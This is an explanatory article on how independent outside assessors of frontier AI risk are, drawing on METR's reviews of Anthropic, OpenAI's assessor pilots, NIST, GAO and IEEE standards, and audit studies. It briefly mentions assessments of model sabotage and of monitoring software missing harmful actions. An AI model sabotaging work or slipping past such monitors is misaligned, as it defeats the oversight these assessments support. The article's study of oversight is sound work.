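# Independence and Review Rights of Third-Party Assessors of AI Risks

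## Who assesses an AI system's risks, and for whom

In a third-party assessment of AI risk, a person or body outside the organisation that makes an AI system examines the system or the maker's claims about its safety. Outside assessors try to elicit dangerous behaviour from a model, check a company's argument that its models pose little danger or, since the autumn of 2026, work in the company's offices with access to its internal tools. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The companies take part voluntarily and, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted, keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

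The vocabulary is not yet settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that operates it. An assessment involves one or both.

### The parties

The system owner is the organisation that builds or runs the system under assessment. For a frontier model, this is the developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The assessor is the outside person or body that examines the system or the owner's claims about its risks. Assessors include government institutes, nonprofits and commercial firms.

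Someone also has to commission the assessment, which means choosing the assessor and usually paying for the work. An assessment is owner-commissioned if the system owner does both, and separately commissioned if someone else does, such as a regulator or an insurer. Some arrangements don't fit neatly into either category. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is funded by donations and takes no fee for its assessments. But AI companies give METR free access to their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The companies also decide which assessors get access, and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that experts have raised this as a concern about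 independence.

Several groups rely on the results of an assessment. A government department or business that wants to use a frontier model can seldom examine it in depth, and Brundage and colleagues argue that a shared independent assessment would save each buyer from having to try. Insurers need some measure of the risk before they will cover it, and investors want to know what risks they are taking on. The public has no contract with anyone involved but bears part of the risk, and until recently it learned about that risk mainly from the companies.

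An assessment can also be meant for the developer that owns the system. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the forum's member companies, includes supplying expertise or extra staff that a developer lacks among the proper functions of outside assessors. Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, is one of four assessors that OpenAI took on in November 2026. The "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Such work may well make a model safer, but it gives outsiders less information about the model's risks than an assessment written for them would, even if Goodfire publishes some of what it learns.

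### Four kinds of work

The oldest and most familiar kind of assessment is testing a model from outside. The assessor gives the model tasks, before or after its release, and scores its responses. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, describes the methods of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. In one, the model uses software tools to try to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Success shows some skill at breaking into computers, and a program can score it automatically. The institute also had experts probe models by hand, and ran studies that compared people using a model with people using existing tools such as internet search. It ran quick automated tests first and followed up worrying results with slower work that could take several weeks.

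The institute thought the science too young for such tests to certify a model as safe. But the tests have had practical effects. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by the UK institute and its US counterpart found safety problems that developers then dealt with before release. Outside testers cannot easily examine anything beyond the model itself, including how the company guards it against theft and what the company's own staff use it for, and some models may never be released outside the company.

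A second kind of assessor reviews a developer's risk report, which is the developer's published case about how dangerous its models are, and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable one, automating research and development was very low. Part of its evidence was a survey about use of the model inside the company. METR thought the survey showed little because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because METR's own tests of the model and the lack of any public report of such automation supported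 it. The review is therefore reassuring about whether the model was dangerous, but not about how far to trust Anthropic's reasoning.

In an embedded assessment, outside assessors get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. NDTV reported that six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic since October 2026, roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Several other arrangements called "embedded" give assessors much less access.

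Unlike the other three, a compliance audit compares what the owner did with a text that sets out what it should have done: a law, a technical standard, or a safety policy that the owner itself has published. If a developer's policy promises certain tests before every release, an auditor would ask for the test records, compare their dates with the release dates, and report whether the company kept its promise, but not whether the promise was a good one. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) pointed out that audits need agreed criteria. It also relayed one commenter's view that an AI audit should come as close as possible to a yes-or-no question if auditors may be liable for false assurance.

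Full audits of this kind are hard to find among recent assessments of frontier developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi observed that none of OpenAI's four November pilots checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. One part of METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) comes close, because it considers whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold for the automation of research, which is a separate question from how dangerous they are. The review agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

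In practice, an assessor can combine these kinds of assessment. METR carried out that review as part of a wider study in which it also saw a private version of the risk report and a large amount of internal data.

### Two ways an assessment goes wrong

An assessor that depends on an AI system's owner may soften its findings. The dependence can be financial, but an assessor that takes no money may still need the owner's permission to return the next year, and a harsh report puts that permission at risk. Much of the evidence in these assessments is ambiguous. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, states that much of the material the assessors could not publish had several plausible interpretations. An assessor that leans towards the milder interpretation each time will produce a mild report in which no sentence is false.

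A company's own staff face the same pressure more strongly, which is the main argument for using outside assessors. NTIA warned that organisations may be more forgiving of themselves than an external evaluator would be. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a release on schedule. Outside assessors avoid some of this pressure, but not necessarily all of it. Anthropic funds the work of Accenture, one of its evaluators, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide reported. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's ties to Anthropic create a motive to soften findings, but they do not show that anyone has done so. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports are evidence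 that an assessor that works by invitation can publish unwelcome findings, at least if it charges no fee.

Assessors can also fail because they know too little about the system. The owner's engineers have worked with it for months or years, while the assessor may have had only a few weeks, perhaps with a slightly different version. Even repeating a developer's test is difficult because it requires a nearly identical model and the original prompts and scoring rules, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that assessors often cannot get all of these. An outside tester may also miss something the model can do, and UK AISI called it an open scientific question how far tests can reveal a model's full abilities. Conversely, a tester who tunes the model on the same tasks later used in the test will overrate it.

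Staff can tell an assessor what documents leave out. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employee interviews "help you find your blind spots". KSL reported that METR, after reading internal data and interviewing employees at Anthropic, concluded that the company's public risk report "overall understates" how much its AI development had sped up. An assessor with only the public report would have had a much harder time reaching that conclusion.

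Softening a report favours the system's owner, but mistakes made through ignorance can make the system look either better or worse than it is. The owner has good reason to complain about mistakes that make the system look worse and little reason to mention those that make it look better. Its comments will therefore tend to correct the unfavourable mistakes and leave the favourable ones in the report, even if every comment is honest.

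### Independence and dialogue

An assessor should have as little as possible to gain or lose from the owner's reaction, so that it doesn't soften its findings. It also needs to learn about the system from the owner, through documents, questions, interviews and comments on drafts. It is hard to combine a high degree of independence with this much dialogue. Brundage and colleagues observe that a company's statements about its own systems draw on inside access but lack credibility with readers, while outsiders may be free of conflicts of interest but often lack the access they need to judge the risk.

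Dialogue also gives the owner a chance to weaken the report. For example, an assessor might report in a draft that a developer's monitoring software missed a third of the harmful actions in a test. The developer might reply that the assessor used an old version of the software, and that the current one missed a tenth. If this is true, the assessor should correct the figure or, better, report both. The developer might instead accept the figure but ask the assessor to change "missed" to "did not prioritise" and move the result to an appendix. Either request could be presented as a correction for accuracy, but the second would weaken a true finding rather than improve the report.

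Brundage and colleagues want companies to have "structured opportunities to correct factual errors" without undue influence on the conclusions. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's original risk report, wrote an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, and published both reviews with an account of the differences. It advised readers to rely on the original. METR (2026) had done much the same in March with two versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models. This is a stronger safeguard than a promise that the company had no influence, because anyone can compare the paired documents and see what changed.

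According to the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's four assessors, may publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule keeps rumour out of public reports, but it also lets OpenAI withhold true information that Apollo can't otherwise prove. Apollo may still say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

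### The assessor's rights and the owner's rights

Arrangements of this kind are easier to judge if one asks of each term whose right it is. The assessor needs:

- to see the system and the evidence about it, and not just the owner's summary;
- to ask questions of the people who know the answers;
- to answer back when the owner disputes a finding or refuses a request;
- to publish what it found.

The owner also has legitimate claims. It may comment on a draft and point out factual errors before the report is final, usually through a factual-accuracy review. It may also protect its secrets, usually through a redaction right, which lets it remove specified kinds of sensitive information.

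Neither of these amounts to editorial control (the final say over a report's conclusions and wording) or a publication veto (the right to stop a report). NDTV reported that Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings on risks, whereas evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access need its approval to publish. Under the agreement described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, keeps editorial control of its report and may say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions. OpenAI receives the report before release and may request redactions of non-public information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is broader than a redaction because it applies to a whole class of models, whatever Transluce finds.

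Even an ordinary redaction right can keep important evidence from readers. In its November study, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a road map for others to go faster", as KSL quoted him. The reason is serious, but outsiders cannot check whether it applies to everything Anthropic removed. METR did secure the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

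### The order of an assessment

An assessment involves a series of decisions, and the early ones limit what is possible later. First, someone has to decide whether a prospective assessor is independent enough, which depends heavily on who selects and pays it. US federal agencies make this decision when they commission security assessments of their own computer systems, and AI developers make it when they invite outsiders in. The system's owner and the assessor then agree on what the assessor may see and which questions it will try to answer, and they may have to renegotiate once the work is under way. The owner checks the assessor's draft for errors and may dispute it, and the parties then decide what to make public. Finally, someone with authority over the system has to decide what to do about the findings, and it helps to name that person before the work begins.

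## How to tell whether an assessor is independent

An assessor can be tied to a developer by more than money and access. An assessor whose contract the developer cannot cancel may still work beside the engineers it is assessing and come to share their assumptions. Definitions of independence differ mainly in which ties they cover. Standards for the relationship between AI companies and outside assessors are still at an early stage, as Brundage and colleagues note, so it makes sense to borrow from federal computer security, government auditing and software engineering, which have worked on the problem for longer.

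### Impartial assessors in federal computer security

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of "controls", or safeguards, for computer systems. Federal programmes that commission security assessments build on it. Control CA-2(1) in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, revision 5) calls for independent assessors, meaning people who can be impartial because they have no actual or perceived conflict of interest. The conflict could concern how the organisation builds, runs or manages the system, or whether its safeguards work. To stay impartial, assessors do not:

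- create a shared or conflicting interest with the organisation where they carry out the assessment;
- assess their own work;
- act as managers or employees of the organisation they serve;
- act as advocates for the organisation that acquires their services.

Despite the third rule, NIST allows an organisation to use its own people as assessors. The two provisions are consistent if "the organisation they serve" means the part of an agency that builds or runs the system. NIST is concerned with assessors inside the system owner's chain of development, operation or management, so a security team from another department could qualify as independent.

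NIST considers contracted assessors sufficiently independent if, for example, the system owner is not directly involved in the contracting process or cannot influence the assessors' impartiality. An outsider can check the first condition from the paperwork, but the second requires a judgement about people and incentives. A developer that selects and pays its own assessor fails the first condition, so it has to argue that it cannot influence the assessor's impartiality.

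In the federal system, the authorizing official, who accepts or refuses the risk of running a system, judges whether an assessor is independent enough. This official decides how much independence the risk calls for and approves the assessment plan before the work starts. Voluntary assessments of frontier models have no equivalent official. The developer first decides whether the assessor is independent enough, and each reader of the report then has to decide again.

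### Threats to independence in government auditing

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, sets standards for government auditors in *Government Auditing Standards*, known as the Yellow Book. The current version (2024) applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025. It separates independence of mind, in which nothing compromises the auditor's judgement, from independence in appearance, in which a reasonable and informed outsider would find no reason for doubt. Readers can check only independence in appearance, because they can't tell, for example, whether an evaluator who owns shares in a developer is being honest.

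The Yellow Book approach is to look for threats to independence, of which GAO lists seven. The AI examples here are invented.

- Self-interest is a financial or other interest that sways the auditor. An evaluation firm might earn most of its income from one developer, or its lead evaluator might be negotiating for a job there.
- Self-review arises when auditors have to judge their own earlier work. A firm helps to build a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, and the developer then hires it to test the filter.
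- Bias comes from political, ideological or social convictions. An evaluator who is certain that AI will cause a catastrophe may read every ambiguous result as a warning, while one who finds the idea absurd may dismiss them all.
- Familiarity comes from a close or long relationship. The head of the assessment team might be married to the developer's head of safety, or have worked with the same staff for six years.
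- Undue influence is pressure from outside the audit organisation. A developer allows four days for testing before a launch, or lets it be known that it will find another assessor if the report is harsh.
- Management participation means that the auditor takes on the work of the organisation's managers. An assessor might sit on the committee that votes on whether to release a model.
- A structural threat comes from the auditor's place within government. A ministry's testing unit might assess a model that screens benefit claims, and report to the official who runs the screening.

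Auditors have to weigh these threats both individually and together, since several small ones can add up. They can often reduce a threat by removing a conflicted person from the team, asking a colleague outside the team to review the work, or having another organisation repeat part of it. GAO asks its own analysts and auditors to attest to their independence every two weeks, according to its *Updating Government Auditing Standards*. AI evaluators could usefully do the same, because a developer may offer an evaluator a job halfway through an assessment.

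GAO holds that auditors who take on management responsibilities for an organisation lose their independence from it, whatever safeguards they adopt. GAO's examples include deciding which recommendations to carry out and running the continuous monitoring that forms part of an organisation's internal controls. The rule matters for AI because Brundage and colleagues want audits to include continuous monitoring of fast-changing systems. An assessor can remain independent while monitoring a developer's models to report to outsiders, but if the developer comes to rely on that monitoring as one of its own controls, the assessor becomes part of what it is supposed to judge. This could happen without anyone deciding that it should, for example if the developer's staff watch less closely because they know the assessor is watching.

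GAO also has a rule for threats to their independence that auditors discover after issuing a report. If knowing of the threat would have changed the report, the auditors must tell the people who received it, take the report off their website, and post a notice of its removal. They then decide whether more work is needed before they reissue it. An AI assessor could adopt this rule almost unchanged.

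### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Software engineers have treated independence as a question of how projects are organised. IEEE, an international engineering association, publishes standard 1012 on verification and validation, the work of checking that a system meets its specification and its users' needs. An annex to the 2004 edition divides the checkers' independence into three parts (IEEE, 2005). IEEE has since revised the standard several times, and the current edition is IEEE (2025). The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also use three dimensions and call independence the "most misunderstood" characteristic of such work.

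Technical independence requires checkers who took no part in building the system and who form their own understanding of the problem. IEEE reasons that people close to a design overlook subtle errors in it. Checkers should also have their own test tools. They may share some, such as a simulation that would cost too much to build twice, but they must first make sure that the shared tool has no faults that could hide faults in the system. By the same standard, an AI assessor that uses a developer's test software and scoring rules has limited technical independence, even if a foundation pays its whole budget. The assessor could at least give the scoring program some answers already known to be dangerous and see whether the program flags them.

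Managerial independence means that the assessors belong to a separate organisation and choose what to examine, by what methods and when. They send their findings to the programme's managers and the developers at the same time, without needing anyone's approval. Financial independence requires an organisation other than the developer to control the budget, so that the developer cannot stop or delay the work by moving the money elsewhere.

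IEEE graded five common arrangements on each part:

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | An organisation separate from the developer | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | An organisation that the main contractor selects, although the contractor does some or all of the development | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
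| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably people who did not build the system | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who work alongside the development team and mainly check that it follows procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Regulations and standards generally require the classical form of independence for software whose failure could cause deaths or the loss of a mission. IEEE considers the modified form appropriate for software one level less critical.

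The word "embedded" can mislead because the IEEE scheme uses it for the developer's own employees, the least independent arrangement on every count, while AI assessment uses it for outsiders, such as the METR staff at Anthropic. Their position is closer to IEEE's integrated form, in which people from a separate organisation work next to the developers and give up some technical independence by doing so. But IEEE's integrated checkers exist to feed results quickly back into development, and their success is closely tied to that of the developers. An assessor that writes for the public should not have its success tied to the developer's.

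The definitions can give different results for the same arrangement. Suppose a developer chooses an evaluation firm and sets aside a separate budget for its work. This resembles IEEE's modified form, which earns the top grade for financial independence because of the separate budget. Under NIST's control, the developer's role in the contracting would immediately raise doubt about the firm's independence. Someone applying GAO's list would also ask how much of the firm's income comes from this developer. The IEEE grade seems too generous here, because the firm still hopes to be hired next year even if this year's budget is protected.

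### Questions to put to any arrangement

Seven questions cover most of what the three definitions have in common. The answers are most useful if they come from a contract or published terms.

- Who selects the assessor? Ideally this is someone with no stake in the system's release. If the owner does it, a reader should ask whether the owner approached other assessors and why it turned them down. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor.
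- Who pays? The answer should include payments in kind and any other business between the two. A statement by METR, which *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes, disclosed that AI companies had provided it with computing credits for research on evaluations. Proportion matters too. A firm that gets 2% of its income from a developer can afford to lose the client, and a firm that gets 60% probably can't.
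- Who sets the scope? This includes the methods and the time allowed as well as the topics. It helps to know what the assessor wanted to examine and did not.
- Who controls access? With frontier models it is nearly always the owner, so the useful follow-up is whether the owner can refuse a request without giving a reason. In an early example, which *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* describes, Google DeepMind let outside groups test its Gemini 1.5 Pro model before release. But they received only a version with safety training and could not retrain it, so they had no direct way to measure what the model could do without that training.
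- Who can end the work? Declining to renew an arrangement is a way of ending it. GAO treats a threat to replace an auditor over a disagreement as undue influence in itself, whether or not anyone carries it out.
- Who edits the report? If the owner can overrule the assessor on content, GAO counts that authority as a threat even when the owner has never used it.
- Where may the staff work next? Evaluators who hope to join a developer have a reason to be agreeable, and those who have just left one may end up judging their own work. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions, and AI evaluators have begun to propose conflict-of-interest rules of their own.

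These questions won't reveal an assessor's convictions or whether it relied on the owner's test software. To find out, a reader has to check the assessor's earlier publications and the methods in the report.

### Three invented cases

The table applies the questions to three assessors of the same frontier developer. A regulator assigns the first assessor, and the developer pays it. The second is a nonprofit that charges nothing but needs the developer's goodwill to get access again. The third is a team of the developer's employees that reports to the board.

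| Question | Assigned assessor | Unpaid assessor | Internal team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | The regulator | The developer, by invitation | The board appoints the team's head |
| Who pays? | The developer, at a rate the regulator fixes | Donors, though the developer gives free use of its models | The developer, from a budget the board approves |
| Who sets the scope? | The regulator sets a minimum and the assessor may add to it | The two sides negotiate | The team, with the board's agreement |
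| Who controls access? | The developer, which has a legal duty to answer requests | The developer, at its discretion | The team, which can see almost everything |
| Who can end the work? | The regulator | The developer | The board |
| Who edits the report? | The assessor | The assessor | The team, but the board decides who sees it |
| Where may staff work next? | Anywhere, including the developer | Anywhere, including the developer | Often in another team at the same company |

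The developer pays the assigned assessor, which looks bad but does little harm. The developer did not choose the assessor, cannot dismiss it and has no say over its rate, so the assessor loses nothing by writing a harsh report. The assessor would probably satisfy NIST's control, since the developer's only part in the contracting is to pay. The more serious weakness is that the assessor's evaluators may take jobs with the developer as soon as the assessment ends.

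An assessor working at a regulator's request has a reason to please the regulator. For example, the regulator may have approved the same model a year ago and would be embarrassed by a damaging report. GAO's independence requirements cover the auditor's relationship with the audited party, not with whoever requested the audit, so a reader who checks only for ties to the developer would miss this pressure.

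The unpaid assessor depends on the developer for access, even though it would rate highest on money alone and does well on IEEE's financial test because its budget comes from donors. The developer decides whether it can return, and losing access may hurt an organisation that exists to study frontier models more than losing a fee would hurt a commercial firm. GAO defines self-interest as "a financial or other interest", which is broad enough to include an interest in keeping access. METR is in a similar position in some respects. Such an assessor becomes less dependent if it works with several developers. It also helps if the developer promises next year's access in advance, whatever this year's report concludes.

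The internal team has by far the best access, and whether it counts as independent depends on the definition. NIST could accept it if it is outside the chain that builds and runs the model. GAO recognises government internal auditors as independent for internal reporting if they answer to the top of the organisation, are outside the management of the unit they audit and need not fear reprisals. A company team that reports to the board could meet similar conditions. IEEE would classify the team as internal and rate its independence as conditional in every respect, partly because developers control the checkers' budget in that arrangement. Here the board controls the budget, which removes part of the objection.

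The team is fairly independent of the engineers who built the model, but not of the company. It is well placed to judge whether a particular safeguard works, and the board has good reason to want a true answer. When the question is whether the company should delay its most valuable product, however, the board also has a financial interest in the answer. The board might reasonably trust the team on both questions, but the public would have much less reason to trust it on the second.

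These three assessors can't be ranked on a single scale of independence. The unpaid assessor is more independent than the assigned one in funding but less so in selection, and both know less about the system than the internal team. Counting each assessor's good answers doesn't settle the ranking either. For example, if the developer could rewrite the report, readers would have little reason to care who chose the assessor.

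Expert review can sometimes make up for an assessor's lack of independence in one respect. If an organisation is too small, or has the wrong structure, to keep assessors out of the system owner's chain of command, NIST lets it compensate by having independent experts review the results for completeness, accuracy, integrity and reliability. A developer could do the same with an internal team's work. This would take less time than a full outside assessment, but the experts might not notice if the team had left out a test.

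## What changes when the assessed party picks and pays the assessor

NIST, GAO and IEEE all treat an assessor's dependence on the system owner as a danger, but their standards do not quantify its effect. To measure it, researchers need a way to detect lenient reports, such as a second opinion on the same factory or bond. Such checks are easier to get in older fields than in AI, and the best evidence comes from pollution control, credit ratings and factory inspections.

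### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with a high potential for pollution. The plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits in three seasons, measures the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw its certificate for false reports. But auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), far less than it cost to take the measurements.

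Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a randomised trial with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered all 473 plants subject to these private audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a reform with four parts:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
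- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money. Plants outside the reform reported paying 24,000 on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

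The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges visit a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors.

The colleges found that the ordinary audits were highly unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney gases, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of their particle readings as just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit.

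Under the reform, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some cheating seems to have continued, because 39% of their particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings. The improvement can't be due to more honest firms joining the scheme, because several firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the reform.

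The plants in the reform also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visit (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. Capping the highest readings shrinks the gap to between 0.11 and 0.14, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the cuts came from the worst polluters, which started furthest above it. The regulator was also most likely to punish these plants. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. Honest reports seem to have changed the plants' behaviour only where the regulator was likely to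 act on them.

The trial doesn't show which part of the reform reduced false reports, because the researchers had too few plants to test the four parts separately and introduced them as a package. Pay for accuracy may have mattered, since reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when it began at the start of the second year, but this comparison over time wasn't randomised. Higher fees alone probably wouldn't have achieved much, because unsupervised auditors could have kept the extra money or passed it back to the plants. The trial therefore doesn't show that random assignment, or payment from a pool, cuts false reports by 80% by itself, and it provides no estimate for an AI policy that copies only one of the four parts.

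### Bond ratings and factory audits

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay Standard & Poor's (S&P) for its bond ratings, but in July 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, but the difference disappeared once issuers paid. On average, S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. The increase lowered the interest rate on the bonds by roughly 0.1 percentage points.

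Comparing S&P's ratings with Moody's can't show which agency was right, since issuers paid Moody's throughout the period. S&P might have been too harsh before 1974, but correcting that should have raised its ratings across the board. In the journal version of the study, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that S&P raised ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where it had more reason to please the issuer. That pattern is hard to explain without a conflict of interest.

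The supply-chain study examines payment with much of the choice of auditor removed. Clothing and electronics brands often send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for violations such as child labour, unpaid wages and locked fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 such audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. It compared each factory with itself at different times. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did, a drop from 6.5 violations to 5.9.

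The brands nearly always decided who would pay, and the researchers found no sign in interviews that this depended on how bad a factory was. Even so, they included payment only as a control in their study of the auditors' training, sex and familiarity with the factory. They also had no equivalent of the colleges in Gujarat, so they could count the violations auditors reported but not the ones auditors missed.

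The effects on bond ratings and factory audits seem small compared with those in Gujarat, where auditing collapsed, though the figures aren't on a common scale. A plausible reason is that payment by the assessed party does much more harm when nobody else is checking the assessor's work. A brand that commissions factory audits wants to know the truth and can go to another auditing company, and investors can compare S&P's ratings with Moody's. In Gujarat, the plants chose and paid the auditors, and the regulator barely looked at the reports.

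### Bias that auditors don't notice

Much of the false reporting in Gujarat must have been deliberate, since fees were often too low to pay for real measurements. Some factory auditors also knowingly leave out problems. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) quotes one as saying that auditors with salaries to pay have to "ignore a whole bunch of things you can sense is a problem".

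*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that deliberate dishonesty is the exception among professionals. The paper followed the collapse of Enron, an American energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. In its theory of "moral seduction", small pressures to favour the client build up gradually, and most auditors don't notice. People scrutinise unwelcome arguments more closely than welcome ones, so an auditor with a reason to prefer a clean result will find the evidence for it more convincing. In a hypothetical AI case, an evaluator might accept a developer's plausible explanation of one strange test result, and the following year treat similar results as already explained. By the third year, the evaluator could be overlooking something serious while sincerely believing that the work is independent.

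Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested part of this experimentally in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. Participants given an affiliation with an interested party shifted their judgements in its favour, even when they had a clear incentive to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said. The experiments studied individual judgement, not audit firms with partners, reviewers and professional rules, so they are stronger evidence that the bias exists than of how large it is in practice.

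If the account is right, even an honest assessor's assurance that the developer's money has no influence is weak evidence. Disclosing a conflict of interest may not help much either. An article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, as summarized on the Management And Accounting Web, argues that people who learn of a conflict can't accurately allow for it, and that auditors who disclose one may become more biased. It also argues that very little ambiguity is enough to bias a judgement.

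### A worked example of the incentives

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluation firm has found a worrying result in a developer's model. It can report the result in full or write a lenient report that treats it as a minor anomaly. The lenient report makes the developer 50 percentage points more likely to hire the firm again, and another contract would bring a profit of $200,000, so leniency is worth $100,000 in expected repeat business. It also saves the $30,000 of further testing that the firm would need to defend a harsh finding. But there is a 2% chance that someone repeats the work and exposes the report, which would cost the firm $1 million in lost clients, an expected loss of $20,000. The firm's expected gain from leniency is therefore $110,000.

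If a pool pays the firm a fixed fee and an outside body assigns its next job, leniency no longer earns the firm $100,000 in future business. The firm still gains $10,000 by being lenient, because it saves work and will probably get away with it. If the developer still picks and pays the firm, but back-checks raise the chance of exposure to 10%, the expected loss from leniency rises to $100,000 and the firm still comes out $30,000 ahead. The firm loses by being lenient only when the outside body both assigns its jobs and back-checks its work.

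| Arrangement | Repeat business | Work saved | Expected loss from exposure | Net gain from leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer picks and pays, 2% chance of exposure | $100,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $110,000 |
| Pool payment and outside assignment, 2% chance | $0 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Developer picks and pays, 10% chance | $100,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Pool payment and outside assignment, 10% chance | $0 | $30,000 | $100,000 | −$70,000 |

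With other numbers, either change could be enough by itself. In general, leniency is profitable if the chance of exposure is below the gain from leniency divided by the cost of exposure. Here that threshold is 13% when the developer picks and pays ($130,000 divided by $1 million) and 3% when a pool pays and an outside body assigns the work. The main benefit of the pool is that much less checking is needed to make leniency unprofitable.

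The outside assignment matters as much as the pool. If the pool paid whichever firm the developer chose, the firm would still want to be chosen next time, and the $100,000 would again favor leniency. With both changes in place, the developer would have to offer more than $70,000 in money or other business on the side to make leniency worthwhile, whereas with the pool alone it would not need to offer anything. Duflo and colleagues reason similarly about Gujarat, where each part of the reform prevents a way of getting around the others.

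The calculation assumes that the assessor knows the report is lenient. An assessor who sincerely believes a lenient report expects a back-check to confirm it, so the threat of exposure should have less effect. Taking away the repeat business should work on both kinds of assessor, because it removes the reason to prefer a lenient conclusion.

### The case for letting the owner pay

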